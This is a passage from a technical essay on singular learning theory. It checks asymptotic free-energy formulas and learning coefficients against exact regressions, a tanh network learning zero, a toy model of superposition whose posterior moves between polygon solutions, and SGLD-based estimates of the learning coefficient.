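In *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models*, Rao (2026) tests the asymptotic formula on a model that can be solved exactly, a linear regression with d coefficients, Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior. The coefficients affect the predictions only through a matrix of rank r, so d − r independent combinations of them have no effect, and the learning coefficient λ is r/2.

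The exact log evidence, which is the negative of the free energy, includes the term −½ log det(I + αS_n). Here α is the prior variance divided by the noise variance, and S_n is the matrix of inner products between the columns of the design. An eigenvalue of S_n that grows like ns contributes ½ log(1 + αns) to the free energy, which is the one-direction formula with h = αs.

Rao fixed d at 6, varied r from 1 to 6, and generated datasets at sample sizes of 50, 100, 200, 400 and upwards. For each dataset, Rao compared the exact log evidence with two approximations. The first subtracts (d/2) log n from the best log-likelihood, as BIC does, and the second subtracts (r/2) log n. If the theory holds at these sample sizes, the error of the first should change by −(d − r)/2 per unit of log n, and the error of the second should stay constant.

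| Rank r | Predicted slope of BIC error | Measured slope | Measured slope with r/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 | −2.50 | 0.01 |
| 2 | −2.0 | −1.97 | 0.03 |
| 3 | −1.5 | −1.49 | 0.01 |
| 4 | −1.0 | −0.98 | 0.03 |
| 5 | −0.5 | −0.44 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The agreement is close. (Rao's formal proposition gives the error the opposite sign, but an excessive penalty makes the estimated evidence too low, as the measurements show.)

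Another of Rao's comparisons shows how much the slope leaves out. Two sets of vectors, one with three members and one with six, span the same three-dimensional space. Their exact log evidences were −297.53 and −297.76. BIC gave −293.80 and −301.75, wrongly putting the larger set about 8 units behind. The penalty based on r gave −293.80 for both. It got the difference between the sets almost right but missed each exact value by nearly 4 units, equivalent to odds of 40 or 50 to 1. This error barely affected the comparison because it was nearly the same for both sets.

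These regressions reach the limit early because r directions are steep enough to count from the smallest sample size and the others are exactly flat. If one of the flat directions had a curvature of 10^(−6) instead, λ would rise by 1/2, but a regression on a few hundred samples would give almost the same slope as before.

### A network that learns to output zero

Neural networks can have a long series of directions between steep and flat. The researcher Dmitry Vaintrob (2026) gives an example in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, where SLT stands for singular learning theory. The network has one input, one output and 128 hidden units:

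f(x) = a_1 tanh(b_1 x) + … + a_128 tanh(b_128 x)

The model has 256 parameters, its inputs follow a standard normal distribution, and the correct output is always zero. The zero function is an established test case. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) drew on an example in Watanabe's 2009 textbook in which a tanh network of growing width learns the zero function.

The loss is the average of f(x)². To see which errors can be detected from the data, Vaintrob expands f as Σ c_k H_k, where the H_k are Hermite polynomials, which are orthonormal under the normal distribution. The loss is then Σ c_k². Each term, or mode, is a separate way for the network to be wrong, and mode k can be detected from n samples only if n c_k² is at least about 1.

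These coefficients shrink fast, at a rate that depends on how far the function extends smoothly into the complex plane. Since tanh(z) becomes infinite at z = ±iπ/2, c_k² falls roughly like e^(−π√k) for odd k when the input weights are no larger than 1. It is about 10^(−7) at k = 25 and 10^(−14) near k = 100. The even coefficients are zero because tanh is an odd function. Vaintrob computed the coefficients for networks with random weights, and they followed the predicted law.

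Mode k thus becomes visible at about n = e^(π√k). Turning this around, n samples reveal the modes up to k = (log n/π)², and half of those are odd. Since each visible mode adds at most about 1/2 to the slope,

λ(n) is at most about (log n)²/(4π²)

This ceiling is 1.2 at a thousand samples and 4.8 at a million. The network's weights can vary in many more ways than its outputs can, so learning to output zero adds little free energy at these sample sizes.

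Vaintrob conjectures that the slope follows a quadratic in log n, rather than only staying below one. The free energy would then grow like the cube of log n until the slope levels off. In a sampling experiment at a series of temperatures, the square root of the estimated slope was nearly linear in log n, as expected under the conjecture. Vaintrob cautions that sampling at low temperatures is "notoriously finicky" and that the measurement could be flawed.

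### The learning coefficient is about 6, not 64

Vaintrob originally gave the learning coefficient of this network as 64, but readers of the post pointed out that this was wrong, and Vaintrob accepted the correction. The original reasoning was that setting all 128 output weights to zero makes the output zero whatever the input weights are. This leaves 128 directions in which the loss rises, half of which is 64. The ceiling above does not reach 64 until n is about 7 × 10²¹, so the limit seemed to lie beyond any possible dataset.

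The figure of 64 is right near a typical solution with zero output weights and distinct input weights. But the coefficient of the whole basin is the smallest of its local values, and the value at the origin, where all the weights are zero, is far lower. Aoyagi (2008), in *Log canonical threshold of Vandermonde matrix type singularities and learning theory*, gives a general formula for networks with one input. For a tanh network with one output and H hidden units learning the zero function, it reduces to

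λ = (H + k² + k)/(4k + 2)

where k is the largest whole number whose square is at most H. With 128 units, k is 11 and λ = 260/46, or about 5.65. For wide networks λ is close to √H/2, so it grows with the square root of the width.

Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, reaches the same value with a counting rule. The rule counts how many of the exponents in the Taylor series of tanh (1, 3, 5 and so on) can be subtracted, in order, from the number of spare input weights, here 128. The first eleven exponents add up to 121, which leaves 7, or 7/23 of the twelfth exponent. The total count, about 11.3, is twice the learning coefficient.

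The rule reflects a trade-off between two ways of making the output small, which are shrinking the input weights and constraining the output weights. Up to a constant, the coefficient of x^m in the network's output is the sum of a_i b_i^m over the hidden units. If every input weight shrinks to size s, this sum shrinks like s^m, so the high powers become negligible without any condition on the output weights. Each low power still requires one condition on the output weights. Shrinking 128 input weights to size s multiplies the prior volume by s^128. For a loss tolerance of 1/n, the best compromise is to shrink them in proportion to n^(−1/46).

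(The published theorems assume bounded inputs, while Vaintrob's are Gaussian. The trade-off involves only the first dozen terms of the Taylor series and gives 5.65 either way.)

Because the exponent is only 1/46, the posterior moves toward the origin very slowly as n grows. Halving the typical input weight would require multiplying n by 2⁴⁶, or about 7 × 10¹³. The geometry that makes λ so small therefore has little effect on where the posterior lies at ordinary sample sizes.

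The correction considerably weakens Vaintrob's numerical claim, because the ceiling now reaches 5.65 at about three million samples instead of 7 × 10²¹. Counting modes therefore shows only that the network's slope is still below λ at a million samples, and no longer that the limit is out of reach. The slope could also reach 5.65 well before it settles there.

The argument still works for wider networks, because λ grows with the width and the ceiling does not.

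| n | Visible odd modes | Ceiling on λ(n) | Width at which λ equals the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.7 | 4.8 | 94 |
| 10⁹ | 22 | 10.9 | 470 |
| 10¹² | 39 | 19.3 | 1,500 |

A network wider than the width in the last column cannot have reached its learning coefficient at that n. These figures are rough because they leave out constant factors and assume outputs of order one. The sample size needed to reach the learning coefficient grows exponentially in the fourth root of the width. With Vaintrob's original coefficient of H/2, it would grow exponentially in the square root of the width.

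The slope is late in the tanh network because its series of ever weaker modes never ends; the number of parameters alone does not cause the delay. If we replace tanh with the identity function, the output is (Σ a_i b_i) x, which has only one mode. Aoyagi's result for linear networks then gives λ = 1/2 for any width of three units or more, and the slope reaches 1/2 almost at once. Kurumadani's bound extends this to polynomial activation functions, giving λ of at most S/2 at any width for a network with one input, one output and S terms in the polynomial.

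In the post, Vaintrob makes an exception for some linear and shallow quadratic models, and for models with around twenty parameters, accepting that their measured slope can reflect the geometry of a singularity.

### Matrices with no gap between zero and nonzero

A linear network can also need a lot of data to reach the limit if its target has many weak components. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob considers a network that learns to write a fixed matrix W as the product of two trainable matrices. The example is motivated by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way of training a large network with less compute by adding products of small matrices to its weights. The free energy depends on W only through its singular values, which measure how strongly W acts along each principal direction.

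If some singular values are exactly zero and the smallest nonzero one is s, the loss is singular, and Watanabe's formula becomes accurate once n is much larger than 1/s². In the weight matrices of real networks, however, Vaintrob finds that most singular values roughly follow a power law, in which the i-th largest is about i^(−α), with α between 0.3 and 0.5. Most are small but nonzero, and no gap separates them from the larger ones.

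According to Vaintrob, treating every singular value below some cutoff as zero and applying the formula to the simplified matrix does not fix the problem at any sample size. It even gives the wrong power of n for the growth of the free energy. The post omits most of the calculation, but a simple count shows the source of the difficulty.

A singular value s counts here as clearly visible if ns² is above √10, and as borderline if ns² is between 1/√10 and √10. With α = 0.5 and n = 1,000, about 316 singular values are clearly visible and about 2,850 are borderline, or about nine borderline values for each clearly visible one. With α = 0.3, there are about 45 for each. Because the singular values follow a power law, more data does not change these ratios until the matrix runs out of singular values.

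Vaintrob calls this example "particularly damning" for the theory but mentions two reasons it might not be. The part of the spectrum that departs from the power law might matter most, or factorising a matrix might be a poor model of Bayesian learning in general. Without the full calculation, the example is better evidence that a cutoff is hard to justify than that the cutoff fails by any particular amount.

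### Truths that lie near a singularity

The target in the zero-function example is exactly singular, but real data will rarely match a simpler solution so precisely. In the earlier loss x⁴ + δx², any positive δ moves λ from 1/4 to 1/2, but the effective dimension changes gradually with n. For δ = 0.001 and a flat prior, the effective dimension is 0.27 at n = 10,000, 0.37 at a million and 0.49 at 100 million. The change happens around n = 1/δ². Below that, the coefficient of the idealised loss x⁴ describes the posterior better than the true λ does.

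Watanabe and Amari (2003), in *Learning Coefficients of Layered Models When the True Distribution Mismatches the Singularities*, analyse this transition with sampling noise included. They place the true distribution at a Kullback–Leibler distance of c/n from the singularity, so that the total evidence for the difference stays constant as n grows. Their result also describes a fixed true distribution at distance K as the sample grows, with c = nK.

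The conference version, *The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine*, analyses a model that predicts y as the sum over j of a·b_j·e_j(x). The functions e_1 to e_N are fixed and orthonormal, and the parameters are a and b_1 to b_N. The learning coefficient is 1/2 if the true function is zero, but if it is clearly different from zero, the model behaves like an ordinary regression on N functions, with coefficient N/2.

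Watanabe and Amari calculate the expected prediction error between these extremes. Multiplied by n, this error is the slope of the average free energy, so it gives the effective dimension. (Their own symbol λ stands for twice the learning coefficient.) For large c, the effective dimension is approximately

N/2 − (N − 1)(N − 3)/(4c)

With N = 6 and c = 50, this is 2.9, and the maximum is 3. If the truth were at distance K = 10^(−6), reaching that value would take 50 million samples.

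The effective dimension does not always rise steadily with c. For N = 2, it exceeds N/2 once c passes about 3.9, then falls back towards it. For N = 3, it exceeds N/2 when c is between about 7 and 23. For N from 4 to 6, the calculated curves stay below N/2 throughout, and Watanabe and Amari state that the same holds for all larger N. So in high dimensions, a nearby singularity lowers the prediction error even when the truth does not lie on it.

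The conference paper also compares this model with the fixed model y = 0. For any constant c, Bayesian selection chooses y = 0 with probability tending to one as n grows, because the larger model's advantage in fit stays bounded while its complexity penalty grows like ½ log n. For a truth at fixed distance K = 10^(−6), the leading terms favour the larger model only above roughly eight million samples, so the simpler model can be favoured up to large sample sizes even though it is slightly wrong.

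### Vaintrob's general objection and the replies

Vaintrob uses these cases and a mean-field analysis of modular addition to argue more broadly that, in realistic networks, neither free energy nor the estimated learning coefficient mainly reflects the geometry of a singularity. Vaintrob still accepts that free energy governs Bayesian learning and that the estimated learning coefficient measures something useful.

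Part of the objection is that Watanabe's theorem holds the number of parameters fixed while the sample size n grows, but a neural network has a great many parameters. In the worst case, the theorem becomes accurate only when n is exponential in some power of the number of parameters. Vaintrob concedes that a worst case is weak evidence by itself, since approximations often work well before theory guarantees that they will.

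Almost any small change to a singular loss removes the singularity or makes it milder, so a slightly wrong model of the loss can give a completely wrong learning coefficient λ. Such errors can come from the architecture or the data, and collecting more samples does not remove them. For example, they can arise when a network approximates a polynomial by a sum of sigmoids.

One reply is that all asymptotic expansions carry this risk, including the Laplace approximation, and scientists still use them successfully. Experiments can then test whether the leading terms dominate at a given n. This is a fair defence of using the theory, but it does not support any particular ranking of solutions. Exact calculations can also settle whether the leading terms dominate, and in the examples above the answer depends on the model.

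A more specific response accepts that the measured slope belongs to a simplified problem. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, by Zhongtian Chen and Daniel Murfet, does this for models that predict text. Chen and Murfet break the distribution of text into modes, using a generalised form of singular value decomposition, and drop the weak ones. Under stated assumptions, they prove that estimates of the learning coefficient are insensitive to modes below a threshold set by the data. The estimates therefore describe an "effective" distribution instead of the true one, and the sampling temperature determines how much detail they include. This also explains how an estimate can be reliable at a parameter that does not exactly minimise the true loss.

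This response partly answers the objection about exactness, since λ can be informative without being the coefficient of the true loss. It does not answer the objection about size. Vaintrob considers size a separate issue because the response, after simplifying the data, still explains the slope by the geometry of the loss landscape. In the tanh example, the slope at ordinary n depends on how many modes are visible.

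The two positions are compatible if there is a clear gap between strong and weak directions. In the first example above, λ_B(n) stays close to 2.5 from about n = 100 to n = 10,000, because B's other twenty directions are far too shallow to affect it noticeably. An idealised model that treats them as flat predicts the posterior well over that range, although the true coefficient is 12.5. Vaintrob likewise expects singularities to matter at fairly coarse scales and in low-dimensional parts of a network. A power-law spectrum produces no such plateau, so the effective dimension must be calculated or measured at the n in question.

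## Sampling the posterior of a small network

Most neural networks have no exact formula for the free energy, but if a network is very small, we can sample its posterior and count how many samples fall in each basin. Chen and colleagues did this for a network with 18 parameters. They compared the counts with the free energy formula, including an estimate of its constant, which makes this the most direct test of the crossover equation on a neural network so far.

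The outcome was not obvious in advance. Daniel Murfet, one of the experimenters, explained in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (Filan, 2024) that nobody knows the formula's lower-order terms, which could have prevented the predicted transitions even in toy systems.

### A network with polygon solutions

Researchers at Anthropic devised the toy model of superposition in 2022 to study how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. In the version that Chen and colleagues sampled, the network compresses six inputs into two numbers and then tries to reconstruct all six:

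f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a matrix with two rows and six columns, b is a list of six biases, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each data point has one non-zero input, chosen at random from the six, with a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The loss L(w) is the average squared reconstruction error.

The six columns of W can be drawn as arrows in a plane, one for each input. If two arrows point in similar directions, an input on one produces a false signal on the other, and a negative bias can suppress that signal. Chen and colleagues derived a closed formula for the loss and used it to find critical points, where the gradient is zero. At the important critical points, the longer arrows form a regular polygon.

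In the 6-gon, all six arrows have length 1.32 and all six biases are −0.62. The 5-gon has five arrows of length 1.17 with biases of −0.28. It ignores the sixth input and always outputs zero for it. The 5⁺-gon also has five arrows, but its sixth output is always 1/12, the average value of that input. The many 4-gons differ in how many outputs are constant or switched off. The catalogue contains 18 families of critical points.

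| Solution | Learning coefficient λ | Loss | Half the squared distance from the origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 7 | 0.06874 | 3.62 |
| 5⁺-gon | 8.5 | 0.06180 | 3.63 |
| 6-gon | 8.5 | 0.04819 | 6.38 |

For these three solutions, the learning coefficient λ is half the number of directions in which the loss rises. Rotating all the arrows together never changes the loss, so the 6-gon has 17 directions in which the loss rises, and λ is 8.5. In the 5-gon, the sixth arrow and its bias can also vary within limits without changing the loss. This frees three more parameters, leaving 14 directions and a λ of 7. In the 5⁺-gon, the sixth arrow must have length zero and its bias must equal 1/12, so those three parameters are fixed again.

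The 4-gons are harder to analyse because the loss is not smooth there. Chen and colleagues used an estimate of their learning coefficient, λ-hat, obtained by sampling near the solution.

### Counting polygons in the posterior

Chen and colleagues gave all 18 parameters a standard normal prior and sampled the posterior with the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS). NUTS is a Markov chain Monte Carlo method that, in the long run, visits each region of parameter space in proportion to its posterior probability. At each sample size n they generated 10 datasets. For each dataset they ran six chains from random starting points, discarded the first 500 steps of each chain, ran 5,000 more and kept every tenth, which gave 3,000 samples per dataset.

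They then sorted the samples into basins by counting the positive biases and the corners of the convex hull, which is the smallest convex polygon that contains all the arrows. A sample with five corners may not be close to the 5-gon, so they also grouped similar samples on a two-dimensional map and inspected examples from each group.

The 5-gon held the largest share of the posterior up to n ≈ 600, and the 6-gon did from n ≈ 700. Inspection of samples at n = 500, 700 and 1,000 confirmed the change. At n = 1,000 the 5-gon still held the second-largest share, followed by the 5⁺-gon.

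They repeated the experiment with fewer inputs. With four inputs, the 4-gon reconstructs the data perfectly, and it dominated the posterior at every n, as the formula predicts. With five, the posterior moved from the 4-gon to the 5-gon as n grew. A 4-gon variant with lower loss than the ordinary one never dominated, also as predicted. The five-input case is a looser test of the crossing point, because the 4-gon's learning coefficient ranges from 4 to 5.5 depending on the direction of approach. With the prior terms described below, the predicted crossing falls anywhere between about n = 190 and n = 380.

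### The prediction of 601

To predict the crossing with six inputs, Chen and colleagues put the difference between the two solutions into the crossover equation:

−0.02055 n + 1.5 log n + 2.7535 = 0

The numbers in the equation are the 6-gon's loss, learning coefficient and constant minus those of the 5-gon. The solution is n = 601, at the lower edge of the range in which the sampled transition occurred. Without the constant, the solution is n = 445, so including the constant raises the predicted crossing by about a third and brings it much closer to the sampled transition.

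Chen and colleagues include only the log prior density at each solution in the constant, which they assume is the leading contribution. With the standard normal prior, the constants differ by 6.378 − 3.624 = 2.754, where each number is half the squared distance of a solution from the origin. *Growth and Form in a Toy Model of Superposition*, an online summary of the experiment, says in a footnote that the figure of 601 is "not to be taken too literally", because it comes from an asymptotic approximation.

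In this calculation, the learning coefficient and the constant both favour the 5-gon, and only the loss favours the 6-gon. The transition is therefore a tradeoff between complexity and accuracy, not a case of volume outweighing the learning coefficient. The transition could still be used to check whether the constant has the right size.

### The missing parts of the constant

The full volume constant also depends on the curvature of the loss and the extent of the flat directions. The closed formula for the loss lets us calculate these terms to leading order, as in the Laplace approximation but with an integral over the flat directions.

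The loss rises in three more directions at the 6-gon than at the 5-gon, which gives the 6-gon three more factors of √(2π/n). At the 5-gon, the sixth arrow and its bias can vary within a region without changing the loss. That region is small because a longer arrow would interfere with the other five outputs. Its volume, weighted by the prior without the prior's factors of 2π, is about 0.22. Each polygon can also be rotated and its corners relabelled, which gives 120 separate circles of 6-gons and 144 of 5-gons. The 6-gon circles are longer, which almost exactly offsets their smaller number.

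| Term | Contribution to the constant (6-gon minus 5-gon) |
|---|---|
| Prior density at the solution | +2.75 |
| Factors of 2π from the three extra directions | −2.76 |
| Room for the 5-gon's free arrow and bias | −1.5 |
| Curvature | −3.2 |
| Number and length of the circles | −0.03 |
| Total | −4.8 |

The factors of 2π alone cancel the term that Chen and colleagues included, and the total has the opposite sign. With a constant of −4.8, the odds in favour of the 5-gon never exceed about 1.2 to 1, and they stay below even once n passes about 110.

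The prediction and the sampler may also have used different losses. The paper's probability model is proportional to exp(−½‖x − f(x)‖²), so the negative log-likelihood contains half the squared error, but the loss used for the prediction omits the factor of ½. If the sampler used the probability model as written, as the paper describes, the difference in loss should be half as large, and the equation with the original constant gives a crossing at about 1,317 instead of 601.

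| Terms in the formula | Crossing with the loss as used | Crossing with the loss halved |
|---|---|---|
| Loss and learning coefficient | 445 | 1,010 |
| The same, plus prior density | 601 | 1,317 |
| The same, plus the other constant terms | about 110 | about 220 |
| Sampled posterior | 600 to 700 | 600 to 700 |

If the sampler used the same loss as the prediction, a crossing between 600 and 700 requires a constant between 2.7 and 4.6. If it used half that loss, the same crossing requires a constant between −3.4 and −2.6, so even the sign of the constant depends on the sampler's loss.

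The figures of 110 and 220 are not reliable predictions either, because the volume law is not yet accurate at such small n. For example, the loss rises only as the cube of the distance beyond the edge of the 5-gon's free region. By a rough estimate, the usable region at n = 600 is still about three times its limiting size, which favours the 5-gon and moves the crossing to a larger n.

The agreement at 601 is weak evidence about the constant, because the calculation leaves out terms as large as the one it includes, and adding them makes the agreement worse. The experiment does show that a neural network's posterior can move from a simpler solution to a more accurate one as data accumulate, and that loss and learning coefficient together can predict the order of the solutions and roughly how much data the change requires. A stricter test would vary the width of the prior or the room along the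 flat directions, and check whether the crossing moves by the predicted amount.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Chen and colleagues trust the sampling only when n is above about 400. With less data, the posterior spreads out and more samples lie far from any known solution or near the border between two basins, so their classification becomes uncertain. High-loss 4-gons, which the main comparison leaves out, also begin to make up a noticeable share of the samples. Chen and colleagues therefore advise against giving much weight to any match between theory and experiment in this range.

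The constant also matters most in this range. The 5⁺-gon and the 6-gon have the same learning coefficient, so only the loss and the constant separate them. With the prior density as the constant, the 5⁺-gon, despite its higher loss, leads the 6-gon until n is about 200. Comparing the two would isolate the effect of the constant, but their predicted crossing is well inside the unreliable range.

The transition from the 4⁺-gon (a 4-gon with one constant output) to the 5-gon has a similar problem. Chen and colleagues predict it at 380 with the constant and 327 without it, a difference of about 16%. Both figures assume that the 4⁺-gon has a learning coefficient of 5, but their estimate is 5.76 (standard deviation 1.53). Using that estimate moves the predicted transition to about 237. The uncertainty in the coefficient therefore affects the prediction more than the constant does.

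Large samples cause a different problem, because the posterior concentrates around each solution and the chains can no longer move between basins. At n = 4,000, most chains started near the 5⁺-gon and rarely left it, and only one reached the 6-gon after starting elsewhere, so the measured shares depended mainly on where the chains started. The diagnostics showed no such failure at the sample sizes used for the main result, but the method can test the formula only over a fairly narrow range of n.

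### From the posterior to training

The same polygons appear when SGD trains the network. Chen and colleagues trained on 1,000 samples, starting close to various 4-gons so that the runs would pass through high-loss solutions. The loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped suddenly, and each plateau matched a known critical point. Each time the loss dropped, the estimated complexity λ-hat stepped up. In one example the network moved from a 4-gon variant to the 4⁺-gon and then to the 5-gon. Fewer than ten of the 30 random seeds produced such a transition. Another 400 runs, started from posterior samples drawn at n = 100, settled on the same plateaus.

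These transitions happen over training time with a fixed dataset, whereas a Bayesian transition happens as the dataset grows. Chen and colleagues propose that whenever training moves from one solution to another, there is also a sample size at which the posterior switches between the same two solutions. They call this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. It allows the posterior to make transitions that training never makes.

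If the constants are equal and training lowers the loss, the hypothesis requires the learning coefficient λ to rise. If the transitions also come in the same order in training as in the posterior, each one must reduce the loss by less per unit of added λ than the one before, because n/log n increases with n. The observed sequences satisfy this condition, although only narrowly around the 4⁺-gon.

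When they included the constants, Chen and colleagues found likely antecedents for all but two of the observed transitions. Both exceptions start from 4-gons with three of their four corners switched off. The estimated coefficient rises by only about 0.2 and 0.07 in these two cases, while the standard deviations of the estimates are close to 1. The predicted crossings also occur at low n, where small changes in the constants can remove them. The analysis therefore neither confirms nor rules out an antecedent for either transition.

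The other transitions support the hypothesis only weakly, because solutions in this catalogue with lower loss nearly always have a higher estimated coefficient. Almost any transition that lowered the loss would therefore fit the hypothesis. A stronger test would need several solutions with lower loss but smaller coefficients, to see whether training avoids moving to them.

Training never showed the transition from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, the clearest one in the posterior. Chen and colleagues suggest that the transition may have a low probability per step, or that the two basins may be far apart or separated by a high barrier. Another likely reason is that small changes in the 5-gon's sixth arrow and bias don't affect any output when both are inside the free region. Their gradient is then exactly zero, so ordinary gradient steps cannot move them towards the 6-gon. The free region that gives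 the 5-gon its low learning coefficient would therefore also prevent a training run from leaving the 5-gon.

The free energy therefore does not fully predict the outcome of training, even in a network whose solutions are known in detail. At n = 1,000 the posterior favours the 6-gon, but a training run on 1,000 samples can remain at a 5-gon. Murfet also told Filan that inferring SGD's behaviour from the Bayesian posterior has no rigorous justification, and that the inference is a prediction that experiments can check.

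### Replications and extensions

Neubauer and Assis write in *Toy Models of Superposition 2* that they began by reproducing the original results, but they report only training runs, and these do not provide a second measurement of the posterior. They used the same network size but different data, in which inputs are 0 or 1 and more than one can be active at once. At each level of sparsity, they trained 200 networks starting from noisy 4-gons and 200 starting from a 6-gon.

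Lower-loss solutions again tended to have higher λ-hat, although Neubauer and Assis caution that its absolute values depend heavily on the sampling settings. Networks that started from random 4-gons seldom reached the 6-gon, even on sparse data for which the 6-gon is optimal. Many had outputs that were switched off and stayed off, which Neubauer and Assis consider the main reason for their higher loss. In a few extra runs with a step size ten times larger, 6-gons appeared more often. This supports the idea that training fails to reach the 6-gon because it is hard to reach from a random 4-gon.

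Their best 6-gon on sparse data has arrows of length √2 and biases of −1. The original catalogue omits it because the loss formula is not analytic there. The omission does not undermine the original comparison, because on the inputs Chen and colleagues used, this 6-gon has a loss of 1/12 (about 0.083), which is higher than the 5-gon's.

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether the time a transition takes is exponentially related to the change in free energy. The hypothesis was borrowed from a law in chemistry in which the rate of a reaction depends exponentially on an energy. Lakkapragada trained 60 toy models of superposition for 4,500 steps each and plotted the logarithm of the transition time against the change in free energy. The fitted line sloped upwards with one method of detecting transitions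 and downwards with a simpler one, so Lakkapragada judged the result inconclusive. Lakkapragada also approximated the free energy using only the loss and λ log n. Even an accurate value would give only the difference in free energy between two basins, while the time to move between them may depend on the barrier that separates them.

Other researchers have applied the idea to larger networks and new settings. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracks λ-hat during the training of a language model with about three million parameters and a smaller transformer that learns linear regression. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* replaces the loss with regret, the reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour. It derives a critical dataset size at which the posterior switches to a solution with lower regret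 and a larger learning coefficient. Neither paper counts posterior samples in competing basins, so the evidence for the constant in a neural network's free energy still comes only from the one experiment with polygons.

In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker model the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material, where some regions are harder to enter than others. They find that, under reasonable training settings, if SGD reaches a local steady state, its distribution is a tempered posterior (one with a different effective temperature) adjusted for how accessible each region is. In the toy model, this adjustment would matter most for the 6-gon, which the posterior favours but training from a 5-gon does not reach.

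## Measuring slope and volume in trained networks

Researchers can count posterior samples basin by basin in a network with 18 parameters, but no sampler can visit all the competing basins in a network with millions. For these larger networks, they start from one trained network and measure the parameter space around it. Some tools estimate how fast the volume of good parameters shrinks as the tolerance tightens, which gives the slope of the free energy, while others estimate the volume itself at a single tolerance. The two measurements can give opposite rankings of the same pair of solutions.

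### Estimating the slope by sampling

The standard estimate of the slope is the estimated learning coefficient, λ-hat, which Lau and colleagues define as

λ-hat = nβ (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*))

Here w* is the trained network, and E is an average over parameters w drawn from a distribution around it, with density proportional to

exp(−nβ L_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

The inverse temperature β is usually 1/log n. The localising term, which contains γ, keeps the samples near w*. If the sampled weight changes barely raise the loss, λ-hat is small.

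Lau and colleagues draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step computes the gradient on a small batch of data, moves the weights a short way downhill, pulls them slightly back towards w* and adds Gaussian noise. The loss climbs at first and then levels off, and only the steps after that count towards the average. If the steps are too small, the loss may not level off in time and the estimate is too low. If they are too large, the estimate is too high or the chain diverges. A negative estimate means that the chain reached parameters with lower loss than w*. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) points out that w* was then not a true minimum.

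Raising the likelihood to the power β has the same effect as having only nβ samples. Apart from noise and the localising term, λ-hat is therefore the effective dimension at scale nβ. With a million samples and the usual β, nβ is about 72,000.

The localising term replaces the prior and also determines which directions contribute substantially to λ-hat. A direction with curvature h contributes ½ nβh/(nβh + γ). With γ = 1 and a million samples, any direction with curvature below 1/72,000 contributes less than 1/4, however the network was initialised.

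The volume constant C has no effect on λ-hat. If V(ε) = cε^λ, the average excess loss at scale nβ is λ/(nβ), whatever c is. For the earlier pair of one-parameter basins, λ-hat would be about 1/4 for the quartic and 1/2 for the quadratic. These estimates would rank the learning coefficients correctly, but at n = 1,000 the posterior favours the quadratic by 5.5 to 1, despite its larger coefficient.

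Other estimators have the same limitation. *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (Takio and Suzuki, 2025) compares a method by Watanabe, which uses the average loss at two temperatures, with one by Imai, which uses the variance of the loss at one temperature. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) describes the mean and variance as first and second responses of the same log normaliser. Both come from derivatives of log Z with respect to β, so multiplying Z by a constant does not change them.

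The same problem affects WBIC, Watanabe's sampling estimate of the free energy, which is the average of nL_n at β = 1/log n. If a basin follows its volume law with multiplicity 1 and we ignore noise, WBIC equals nL_n(w*) + λ log n, which omits the −log C term. Takio and Suzuki cite a theorem that exactly one temperature makes WBIC equal the free energy. In this case that temperature is 1/β = log n − (log C)/λ, so finding it requires knowing C.

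*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* recommends measuring λ-hat at several temperatures and extrapolating, because the estimate's bias shrinks only like 1/log(nβ). For example, the slope for the cross-shaped loss a²b² is 1/2 − 1/(log n + 1.96), which is 0.39 at a thousand samples and still only 0.44 at a million. Extrapolating gives a better estimate of λ, but the uncorrected λ-hat is closer to the effective dimension at the actual sample size.

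### Networks whose coefficient is known

To check λ-hat, researchers need networks whose learning coefficient they can calculate. Deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices with no non-linear step in between, are the largest such class, because Aoyagi published a formula for their learning coefficient in 2024. Lau and colleagues randomly generated more than 500 of these networks, with about a thousand to 100 million parameters each, and ran SGLD for 10,000 to 50,000 steps on each one. The estimates closely matched the theoretical values across the whole range, including at solutions found by training.

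Furman and Lau also compared SGLD with a slower sampler that uses the full dataset at every step and corrects its numerical errors. On a small network of rectified linear units, the two samplers gave nearly the same estimates at every sample size from 100 to 100,000.

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, identified a weakness in the original benchmark. Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest coefficient among the optimal solutions, but the coefficient at a randomly generated solution can be larger. They therefore built solutions whose coefficients are known exactly. These include solutions with the smallest possible coefficient, in networks of up to 100 million parameters, and more typical solutions, in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters.

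SGLD's estimates were accurate at typical solutions but consistently too low at the most degenerate ones. Two variants that adapt the step size to each weight gave overestimates at typical solutions, but their estimates varied less and they worked over a wider range of step sizes. Comparisons between solutions of different degeneracy can therefore be biased, and the bias depends on the sampler.

No theorem yet explains why these samplers work as well as they do. Existing guarantees for SGLD assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows, and Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that deep linear networks with two or more layers violate this assumption. They also note that in these networks λ is always half the number of directions that lead away from the set of solutions. In general λ can be smaller, as in the quartic basin, which has one such direction and λ = 1/4, but the benchmark contains no solutions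 of that kind.

When the true value of λ is unknown, λ-hat is mainly useful for comparisons. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, with different settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each gave a lower λ-hat and higher test accuracy, even where the training loss had reached zero. These results relate the slope to generalisation, but the experiments did not measure the volume constant.

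### From slope to free energy

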